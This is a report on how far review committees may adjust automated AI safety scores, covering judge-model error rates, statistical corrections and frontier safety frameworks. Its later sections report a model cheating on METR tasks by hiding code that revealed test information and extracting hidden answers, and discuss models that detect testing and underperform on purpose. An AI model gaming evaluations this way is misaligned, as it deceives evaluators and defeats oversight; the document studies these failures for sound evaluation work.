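# Limits on human adjustment of automated AI safety scores

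## How an automated safety score is made and where people can change it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves harmfully or could help somebody do harm. Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators run these tests before a model is released. In many of them, software sends the model a fixed set of requests, a grading program or a second AI model marks each response, and a fixed formula turns the marks into a number. That number is the *automated score*, a safety result produced without human judgement on the case at hand.

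The score then goes to people, some of whom may be able to raise it, lower it or set it aside before anyone acts on it. This report calls those people the *review committee*, whatever their title in a given company. AI evaluators and developers have mostly left the extent of that power to discretion. Bank supervisors, credit rating agencies and the bodies that allocate donated organs have set numerical limits on similar adjustments, and the firmest evidence about such limits comes from their fields.

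The case for automatic grading is mostly cost. RAND, the American research institute, notes in a report on AI graders that expert graders are slow and expensive. It also lists problems with automatic graders: bias, fragility, and disagreement with experts, particularly in scientific and safety-critical fields. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. The document does not cover how to interpret the results, so its advice ends roughly where a review committee starts work.

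### One evaluation from start to finish

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice of a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Breaking these stages into smaller steps makes it easier to see who can change what.

*AILuminate* (2025), which describes a benchmark by MLCommons, covers nearly every step in producing a safety score. The test uses 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons keeps this official set secret so that developers cannot fit their models to it. About half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful. The rest imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher,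 but is not an expert attacker.

Software sends every prompt to the model under test, stores the response, and passes both to *judge models*, which are AI models that grade the responses. MLCommons uses several judges at once to reduce the risk that one skews the result in favour of its own developer's systems. A combining rule, also secret, merges their labels into one verdict of violating or nonviolating for each response.

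Aggregation is a line of arithmetic. The score S is the percentage of violating responses:

S = (violating responses ÷ all responses) × 100

MLCommons then divides S by the score of a reference system chosen from the better small, openly available models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 earns Good, from 1.5 up to 3 earns Fair, and 3 or more earns Poor. Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute threshold, which is at most 0.1% violating responses.

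A *decision threshold* is any score or capability level at which a different action, such as withholding release, is required. A bar like this becomes one when someone ties an action to it. MLCommons designed the overall grade for readers with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?", but leaves the answer to them.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, tied a model's risk score to what OpenAI could do with it. The company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop further only those at "high" or below, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the levels to two, High and Critical, each with its own required safeguards. In August 2026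 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework again, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Many numbers in an evaluation report trigger no action. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, separates mandatory gates, which a system must pass before release, from diagnostic metrics, which engineers use for debugging. It also argues that the gates should vary with the scenario and the system's autonomy. Limits on human changes matter mainly for the gates, because a committee that rewrites a gate changes what reaches the public. Rewriting a diagnostic metric may still mislead an engineer.

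### Three places where people can step in

The first place where people can change a score is the grade of a single output. In Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a reviewer who thinks the grader got a response wrong can enter a new value with their name and a reason. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that the software keeps the old value in a history and automatically recomputes the aggregate.

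Replacing the judge is a coarser version of the same step. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to run a different grader over stored outputs. By default, the new scores are added alongside the old ones, but the user can choose to overwrite them. A new judge can change hundreds of grades at once without anyone having to defend them individually. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark study that tests graders, states that a judge score "is not a property of the target model alone".

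The committee can also change the aggregate score without changing the grades, sometimes for reasons that no single response shows. For example, the International Network warns that models trained on the test questions can score higher than they would on new ones, and a committee that suspects this would want to lower the score. Changing the score by a stated amount is called an *adjustment*.

The committee may also accept the score but dispute what should follow from it. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots. They warn that a poor score does not necessarily make an application unfit for deployment, because a login requirement, for example, can make attacks less likely in ways the test does not capture. They also warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. They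 offer no general passing mark. They recommend that each organisation set its own and that people read through the failures to decide whether they are tolerable, which makes human judgement about the acceptable level part of the ordinary procedure.

People can also use their judgement at this point to be more cautious. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary results for Astra, then an unreleased model, and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Although it had made no final determination, it paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

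An *override* is a decision that sets aside the automated score or the level it implies. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for people who work alongside AI agents, between feedback, which corrects an output, and control, which approves, vetoes or overrides an action. The difference matters to rule-writers because a rule can limit the size of an adjustment, whereas an override leaves the failing score unchanged on file and the model is released anyway.

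A *cap* is the largest adjustment that the ordinary procedure allows. It does not restrict overrides, but a rule about who must approve them does. OpenAI's 2023 framework left release decisions to the company's leadership and gave the board a veto. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a board committee may oversee them.

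Rules like these specify who must approve a change to the score but don't limit its size, so a twenty-point change is allowed if the right people sign it. A cap limits the size instead. It blocks the twenty-point change but allows a two-point one, even when those two points determine whether the system is released.

### Which way is safer

A rule that limits changes to a safety score also has to state their direction, because a higher score means safer in some tests and more dangerous in others. Goh and colleagues compute the share of safe responses, so higher is safer. Other testers report the same result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a harmful response, so higher is more dangerous. Higher is also more dangerous for the AILuminate percentage and the scale in *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules)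 in several languages. *IndicSafeEval* uses a judge model that gives 1 for a clear refusal and 5 for full compliance with a harmful request.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports one measure where higher is better and another where higher is worse. The first is the mark its judge gives each response, from −2 to +2, and the second is the share of marks below zero. The marks combine safety with helpfulness, so the average may improve because answers are more useful rather than because fewer are dangerous.

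Confusing the direction of an adjustment would do the most harm on capability tests. A high score on a test of hacking skill indicates danger, so a tester who fails to draw out the model's full ability gets a low score that looks reassuring. If an organisation wrote the rule "no more than five points upwards" for a refusal test, where higher scores are safer, and then applied it to the hacking test, the rule would restrict the cautious correction and leave the lenient one unrestricted. "Towards safer" and "towards more dangerous" are clumsier than "up" and "down", but they mean the same thing on both tests.

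### A score of 72, a threshold of 75

In a hypothetical safety test of 500 requests, the score is the percentage of responses graded safe. A model gives 360 safe responses and fails on the other 140, so it scores 72. Release requires at least 75. The review committee looks at the failures, decides that the grader was too strict, and proposes a score of 80.

| What the committee does | Score | Release? |
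|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | No |
| Adjusts by 8 points, with no cap | 80 | Yes |
| Adjusts by 5 points, the most that a 5-point cap allows | 77 | Yes |
| Regrades 15 of the 140 failures as safe | 75 | Yes |
| Removes 20 of the 140 failures as ungradable | 75 | Yes |
| Overrides the result | 72 | Yes |

In the third row, the cap took three points off the committee's proposal, but the model still passed because it was only three points short of the threshold and the cap allowed five. Under this rule, the committee can pass any model that scores at least 70, so the working threshold for a model it favours is 70. No single number can settle how wide a cap should be or whether it should narrow near the threshold.

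The regrading row shows a way around the cap. Reviewers change fifteen verdicts, 3% of the test, and the software recalculates the aggregate score. Each change may look reasonable by itself, and a cap that covers only direct adjustments to the aggregate would not apply. A rule-writer therefore has to decide whether corrections to single grades count towards the limit. There is a fair argument that they should not, since a corrected grade rests on a particular response that others can look up, while an adjustment to the total does not. If corrections are left out of the limit, something else has to restrain them.

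Removing responses is subtler still, because it changes no verdict from unsafe to safe. The denominator shrinks from 500 to 480, and 360 out of 480 is 75%. Every run of the software involves choices like this. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error, and one unreadable grader verdict. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the error had occurred while the model was still working, and the user had set Inspect to grade unfinished work, a verdict of "incorrect" would have made the accuracy 1/3. That setting has a good technical purpose, but in this toy example it lowers the accuracy by 17 percentage points without anyone disputing an answer.

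Thresholds magnify all of this, since they turn a continuous number into a yes or a no. On AILuminate's 12,000 prompts the bar for Excellent works out at 12 violating responses. A model with 13 misses it, and one regraded response puts it over. (When MLCommons set that bar, the systems it tested were well short of it.)

A model's relative grade can change even when its own responses and their grades stay the same. Suppose a model has 1.4% violating responses and the reference system has 1.0%. The ratio is 1.4 and the model's grade is Good. If someone then regrades 12 of the reference system's responses as harmless, the reference rate falls to 0.9%, the ratio rises to about 1.56, and the model's grade drops to Fair.

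MLCommons itself says that the error band around a result can span several grades, so a committee that doubts a near miss may well have good reason. Evaluators can measure how often judge models err.

A rule for review committees has to balance the risk of leaving a wrong score uncorrected against the risk of letting people with a stake in the result raise a correct one. Suppose a model scores 72, but the judge model mistook 40 harmless responses for harmful ones and the correct score is 80. A ban on changes would then hold back a model that meets the standard. If the judge had erred in the other direction, the same ban would allow the release of a model that doesn't. Now suppose 72 is correct, but the launch date is close and the committee answers to the executives who set it. The records can look identical in both cases, with a score of 72, a proposal to change it to 80, and a written explanation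 that the grader was too strict.

Developers who complain that AILuminate's judges were too harsh will often be right about some of the responses. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violating responses as possible, so they also flag many harmless ones. The grades correct for much of this bias because they compare each system with a reference system scored by the same judges, but the raw percentage does not. Developers can therefore point to real errors in individual judgments even when they are wrong about the overall score.

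## How wrong automated scores are and how a human sample can correct them

If a committee says a judge model is too strict, people can check by labeling a sample of the same responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then counting the disagreements. The counts give the judge's *sensitivity*, which is the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its *specificity*, which is the share of safe responses it passes. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other, so a single agreement figure is little help in deciding whether to raise or lower a score.

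### Judge models against human labels

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a defence against harmful spoken requests to AI models and audit the judge model used to evaluate it. People labelled 500 responses without knowing which model had answered, whether the defence was on or what the judge had decided.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: safe | 271 | 43 |
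| Humans: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The automated judge and the human reviewers agreed on 90.8% of responses. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that humans labeled unsafe (98.4% sensitivity) and cleared 271 of the 314 they labeled safe (86.3% specificity). In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a lawful alternative, but the judge flagged the response because of its topic.

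A developer could fairly complain that that judge is too strict, but most of the seven judges in *Who Judges the Judges?* were too lenient. The benchmark compares them on about 35,000 responses to Chinese requests with disguised intent. The most sensitive judge, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 63.5% of the unsafe responses, and the least sensitive, WildGuard, caught 23.1%. WildGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe responses, while PolyGuard wrongly flagged 68.9%.

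The benchmark's reference labels mark about 20% of these responses as unsafe. The published error rates imply that WildGuard alone would have reported about 7% and PolyGuard about 64%. YuFeng-XGuard would have reported 23%, which is close only because its false alarms roughly offset the unsafe responses it misses. Qwen3Guard can also label a response "disputed". Its figure is about 15% if the evaluator counts disputed responses as safe and 24% if they count as unsafe, so this choice determines whether it underestimates or overestimates the unsafe share.

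The reference labels come from AI models and are only partly checked by humans. Three strong models voted on each response, a fourth settled disagreements, and three experts checked samples blind, from 20% of the unanimous cases up to 80% of the three-way splits. Any mistake that all the strong models share could remain in the labels the experts did not check.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses only human labels, 6,642 in total, for responses that four openly available models gave to attacks. It tests four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests, and 58% of the time on a larger model's responses to the same kind of request.

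Those accuracies look worse than a whole test would. The labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. The design also leaves open how many harmful responses that first judge missed. It does show how often the first judge raised a false alarm: people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but its counts and the spread of its ratings fit this reading.)

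False alarms matter most when an attacker gets many tries. One attack in the study makes small random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times, and counts as a success if the judge flags at least one response. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, found an automated judge lenient in a much smaller test of 54 outputs, which three models produced on 18 items. Each item depends on whether a piece of text is an instruction or a quotation. Although the judge could see a description of the expected behaviour for each item, it agreed with none of the 11 risk labels Reynolds had assigned, caught three of seven policy violations, and scored ten of 11 partial successes as full successes. It agreed with Reynolds on safety risk for 72.2%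 of outputs, less than the 79.6% it would have reached by always answering "no risk".

The human evidence in that comparison is limited, because Reynolds wrote both the items and the labels, and with only 18 items the intervals are wide. Human labels also need checking. In one item, models had to follow "the previous instruction" when two instructions could qualify. The expected behaviour was to point out the ambiguity, but all three models picked a reading, and they didn't all pick the same one. Reynolds now treats the reference answer as possibly defective.

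A committee therefore has to measure how strict or lenient its judge is, rather than assume it, using material similar to what the judge graded.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some of the uncertainty in a score comes from which requests happen to be in the test. The model that scored 72 on 500 requests has a 95% margin of about 4 points either way from this alone, which is enough to reach the threshold of 75. On 12,000 requests the margin would be 0.8 points. But a longer test doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge mistakes warnings for harmful advice, those mistakes will make the score about as far off on 12,000 requests as on 500.

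A judge's random errors can bias the measured rate of unsafe responses. Suppose a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, on safe and unsafe responses alike. If half the responses are unsafe, the errors cancel. If only 5% are unsafe, the measured rate is 14%, because there are many more safe responses to misjudge. The errors cancel only when as many safe responses are marked unsafe as unsafe responses are marked safe, which usually won't happen with a fairly safe model.

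Using several automated judges helps if they make different mistakes, but the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same ones. On some kinds of request, they were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the humans. When every other judge had got a response wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. A vote among judges, like the one in AILuminate, doesn't remove mistakes that they share.

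Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separate the two kinds of disagreement with a regression model. In its simple form, a response's underlying score is

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

where "grader" is +1 for the machine and −1 for a human, and "model" distinguishes two AI models under test in the same way. The gap between machine and human is then 2β₁. Cut-off points, which the method estimates from the data, turn φ into a mark from 1 to 10. Further terms can show whether a grader favours models from its own family, whether it prefers long answers, or whether it is harsh only on certain questions. Each estimate comes with an interval.

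In one example from Dubois and colleagues, a standard measure of agreement between graders came out below zero, which normally suggests that the grades are useless. Agreement rose sharply when they removed each grader's estimated strictness and recalculated, so the graders had mostly differed by a constant shift. An evaluator can subtract a constant shift, but not scattered disagreement. They simulated all of their data, so the paper demonstrates the method but doesn't show how real graders err.

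### Correcting a rate with known error rates

For a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict the correction takes one line. A judge's measured unsafe rate has two parts, the unsafe responses it catches and the safe ones it wrongly flags:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true unsafe rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

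The measured rate is the share of responses that the judge flagged, and the true rate is the share that people would have labelled unsafe. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both cite epidemiologists' work on the formula's margins of error.

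In the speech audit the judge flagged 43 + 183 = 226 of 500 responses, a measured rate of 45.2%. The corrected rate is

(0.452 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) = 0.315 / 0.847 = 37.2%

People labelled 186 of the 500 responses unsafe, which is also 37.2%. The two figures had to match because the error rates came from those same responses, so the match only checks the arithmetic.

The formula is useful for responses that nobody has labelled. If the same judge flagged 30% of a new model's responses, the corrected rate would be about 19%. However, the specificity was estimated from 314 safe responses, and sampling error in that estimate alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere between roughly 15% and 23%.

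A larger problem is that the error rates may not carry over to the new model. Lin and colleagues drew a stratified sample of responses from five models, with and without the defence, and added two kinds of attack on one model. The specificity of 86.3% is an average over that mixture and need not hold for any single model in it. Their results show that it doesn't hold for Qwen3-Omni, one of the five. With the defence off, the judge flagged only 7.2% of that model's responses to a set of 250 harmful spoken requests. A judge that wrongly flags 13.7% of safe responses could hardly flag so few, and the formula returns an unsafe rate of about −8%. A negative rate is impossible, so the error is obvious here. If the judge had flagged 20%, the formula would have returned a plausible 7%, and the error could have gone unnoticed.

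Correction is also less reliable when the judge is weak, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which measures how well the judge separates unsafe responses from safe ones. This denominator is 0.85 for the speech judge but only 0.20 for WildGuard on the Chinese test, so a one-point error in WildGuard's measured rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. It is negative for PolyGuard, which flagged safe responses more often than unsafe ones. Where a judge this weak can be replaced, that should be done instead of correcting its scores.

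*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. In the speech audit this gives 36.6%, close to the result of the full correction because the judge missed only three unsafe responses. On the Chinese test it would give a rate that is much too low, reducing YuFeng-XGuard's 23% to 13% when the reference figure is 20%.

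A review committee that reads only the responses marked as failures can find false alarms but not misses, so every correction makes the model look safer. In the YuFeng-XGuard case, even honest reviewers who correctly judged every response they read would turn a nearly accurate score into one that is much too favourable. The human sample therefore has to include responses that passed.

### Prediction-powered inference

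Borrowed error rates are unnecessary if people label some of the new model's own responses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published a general method for this in *Science* in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*. The judge grades a large number of responses, people grade a small random sample of them, and the estimate is

unsafe rate = judge's rate on the large set + average of (human label − judge label) on the small set

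where a label is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The second term measures the judge's bias on this model and removes it. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of judge labels / N + variance of (human − judge) / n)

where N is the number of responses in the large set and n the number that people labelled. The formula treats the two sets as independent.

Suppose a judge flags 44% of 10,000 responses, and people label a random 500 of them and find the same number of disagreements as in the speech audit, 43 false alarms and 3 misses. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (3 − 43) / 500, or −8 points. Adding it to the judge's 44% gives an estimate of 36%, plus or minus 2.7 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.2 points, and matching 2.7 without the judge would take about 1,200 human labels.

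*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to ranking systems, where people label single documents but the score belongs to a whole query. It adapts the calculation to that mismatch and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live product. The paper stresses that every extra machine grade reduces the variance without adding bias. This is true, but the gain becomes negligible once N is large, because the first term under the root is then tiny and the rest depends on the number of human labels and how closely the judge agrees with them.

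With poor judges, there may be no gain. Given the error rates in *Who Judges the Judges?*, the basic method would not beat the human labels alone for any of the seven judges, because their disagreements with the reference labels vary at least as much as the labels themselves. A refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, also from 2023, gives noisy machine grades less weight. With this refinement, using YuFeng-XGuard would reduce the human labelling needed by about a quarter. Statisticians are still working out how best to handle judge models. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses imperfect judges, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) addresses small samples, and both cite this line of work.

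Small random samples cannot confirm that a system meets a very strict threshold. AILuminate's top grade allows at most 0.1% violating responses, and at that rate a random sample of 500 would contain an unsafe response about half the time or less. If people reviewed 500 responses that the judge had passed and found no violations, up to 0.6% of the responses it passes could still be violations, six times the limit. To verify such a result, an evaluator needs thousands of human labels, or a sample that includes more of the suspicious responses and is weighted to correct for that.

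### Errors that relabelling cannot find

Every method so far checks the grades on a fixed set of responses. But a score can mislead even when every grade is correct, if the test uses the wrong requests. The four models in *Who Judges the Judges?* gave unsafe responses to between 0.9% and 3.4% of plainly worded requests, and to between 11.7% and 30.1% of disguised versions. The two sets differ somewhat in form, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of disguise. Still, an evaluator with only the plain set would have reported that all four models were rather safe, and relabelling the responses would not have changed that. The most effective disguise, which hides a short answer in the first letters of separate pieces of text, drew unsafe responses 91% of the time on average. The judges also did especially badly on it, catching at most about a quarter of those responses.

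That benchmark also collects only one response per request, so a model that complies once in fifty attempts will usually look safe, even though a persistent user can keep asking until it complies.

The labellers' definition of harm is another limit. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would have failed in practice. That makes sense for a test of refusals, but a committee can learn little from it about whether the model can help somebody do damage, which takes an expert or an experiment to settle.

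A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It could refuse requests during the evaluation that it would comply with in use, or perform below its ability on a test of dangerous skills. In both cases, human labellers would correctly grade the behaviour they saw, but a statistical correction would give a narrow interval around a score that doesn't describe the deployed model. None of the four audits compares behaviour under test with behaviour in ordinary use, so they don't measure this error. An evaluator who suspects it needs other evidence, such as records of real use or tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

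### What this leaves for a committee

In the earlier example a model scored 72, the committee thought the grader too strict, and it proposed 80. Whether that is reasonable depends almost entirely on the judge. Applying three of the measured pairs of error rates to the same score of 72 gives:

| Judge | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the speech audit | 98.4% | 13.7% | 83 |
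| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 70 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 43 |

The committee could find wrongly flagged responses in all three cases, but should raise the score only in the first. These error rates come from very different tests and wouldn't apply directly to a real case.

A random human sample can therefore replace the committee's estimate of how strict the grader was. The evaluator fixes the sample size and the formula before anyone sees the score, and the labelers don't know which model they are grading or what decision depends on their labels. The resulting estimate, unlike the committee's, comes with an uncertainty interval. If that interval includes the threshold, collecting more labels will usually help more than further discussion.

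The human sample cannot settle what should count as unsafe. *Who Judges the Judges?* labels a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe because the response repeats the message without a warning. Many reasonable people would disagree, and the measured error rates would change if they did the labelling. A committee that objects to such labels is objecting to the labelling policy, and should change it for every model rather than adjust one model's score.

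A corrected rate also doesn't distinguish trivial failures from grave ones. In the same benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest unsafe rate of the seven risk categories, but the highest rate of responses that offered practical help with something harmful. People still have to judge how much such failures matter and whether the test covered what users will really do. A committee's opinion on these questions needs its own weight against the score, and a cap is useful for limiting how far that opinion can move the score.

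## What AI evaluators and developers allow now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps between a test result and a release and names the people who take them, but it doesn't limit how many points or levels those people may move a result. The rules on thresholds and acceptable risk in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, don't set a limit either. Both documents do restrict the direction of human changes and the conditions under which people may make them. Other developers may have caps, and either of these companies could have one in a private procedure, but outsiders can only hold a company to what it publishes.

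### Limits without numbers

OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests. For each test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a level of performance suggesting that the model may have a dangerous capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a review committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has that capability. The group weighs the scores with all the other evidence, including how sound the test methods were, and can override the test results.

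Under the framework, the group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The framework describes a finding of "not crossed" only for models whose automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds. If a test went over its threshold and the group thinks the test was faulty, the group can order more research, but it is unclear whether it may clear the model without any. A strict reader could take this as a ban on lenient overrides, though a weak one, because the framework lists the group's options only as examples.

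Several other provisions favour caution. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users might later get from it. If a model seems to underperform on purpose, OpenAI proposes either to test it in a way that overcomes this or to use a conservative upper bound. It also starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. According to Help Net Security, it took the same approach to advanced biology skills in 2025 as to Astra. These rules set the direction of a correction but not its size, so a committee could satisfy some of them with a very small correction.

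The closest thing to a limit on the size of a change applies to safeguards, not scores. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last requirement restricts how far OpenAI can go, but the restriction is only as strict as the least careful competitor's safeguards. If that competitor has almost none, only OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk prevents a large reduction.

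Google's framework has a different gap, because it lets people move the warning threshold. Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and sets an earlier "alert threshold" for each. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still distant from that level, Google's response may include updating the alert threshold.

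Suppose a test of hacking skill triggers an alert at 75, with higher scores indicating more danger, and a model scores 78. Raising the alert threshold to 85 would put the model seven points below it, and so would lowering the model's score by ten points. A five-point cap on score adjustments would prevent the lower score but not the higher threshold, which would also apply to every later model until someone changed it back.

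This is reasonable because Google places its alerts only slightly before the critical level. If a model trips an alert while still far from that level, the alert was probably in the wrong place. Google can also tighten alerts when progress is so fast that the margin no longer looks adequate. But the framework gives no number for "distant" or for how far an alert may move.

Google also recommends a level of security for the weights of models that reach a critical capability. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.) The ordinary procedure allows Google to override this recommendation. A model may go ahead with less security if Google still judges it adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It may also go ahead if Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

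One obstacle to capping a committee's adjustments at, say, five points either way is that a cap needs a numerical scale. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, so a cap could not be applied to them.

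Capping the number of levels by which a committee can change a result would hardly help at OpenAI, whose framework has only three possible results (below High, High and Critical). A one-level cap would stop a committee from moving a model from Critical to below High in one step, but it would allow every other change, including a move from High to below High, which removes the requirement for High-level safeguards before release. To restrict that move, a cap would have to apply to the scores underlying the levels.

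### One scoring rule and a twentyfold difference

A human decision can also change a result substantially even if nobody adjusts the final score. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures what AI models can do, had to decide in June 2026 how to count cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was testing the model on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

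METR counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It got three very different estimates, depending on what it did with those attempts:

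| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven full-time working weeks. The 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos.

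A made-up test shows how one rule can have so large an effect. A model gets ten attempts at each of four tasks, which would take a person 2, 8, 32 and 128 hours:

| Task length | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 32 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 128 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 60% at 8 hours and 30% at 32, and it crosses 50% at about 13 hours, assuming a straight line between the two points with task length on a logarithmic scale. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate at 32 hours becomes three out of six, so the horizon is 32 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% on all three longer tasks and never falls to 50%, so the horizon is beyond the longest task in the test. The choice of rule affects only 11 of the 40 attempts, but most of them are on the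 long tasks, which determine where the success rate crosses 50%.

Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model solved the problem it was given, and an evaluator who does this for every model can compare them. But a criminal who uses the model may not care whether it followed the rules, and extracting hidden source code takes skill. Counting cheating as failure, the standard rule, also gives the most reassuring figure on a test where a higher result is more dangerous. Discarding the attempts may make the estimate too high. If the model cheats mostly when it can't solve a task honestly, most of the discarded attempts would have been failures.

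METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on how well evaluators detect cheating and how they count it. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval runs to 11,400 hours. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure. METR also believes that its prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so an evaluator can affect the score before the model starts a task.

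The standard estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. That interval covers only the uncertainty left after the evaluator has chosen how to count cheating attempts. Excluding those attempts is also defensible and gives an estimate of 71 hours. A reader who saw only the standard estimate and its interval wouldn't know that another defensible rule gives a figure outside that range.

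A cap on adjustments to the final score would have had no effect here, since nobody adjusted it. A committee limited to a 10% change could still have picked either 11 hours or 270 hours through its choice of rule. METR was restrained because it already had a standard rule and published the results of the alternatives alongside it.

After the automated measurement failed, METR used expert judgement to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. Based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

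That judgement was probably reasonable, but the evidence has weaknesses, and some of it came from the developer. The argument from the trend holds only for models that follow the trend, while a threshold is meant to catch a model that departs from it. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

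### Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse

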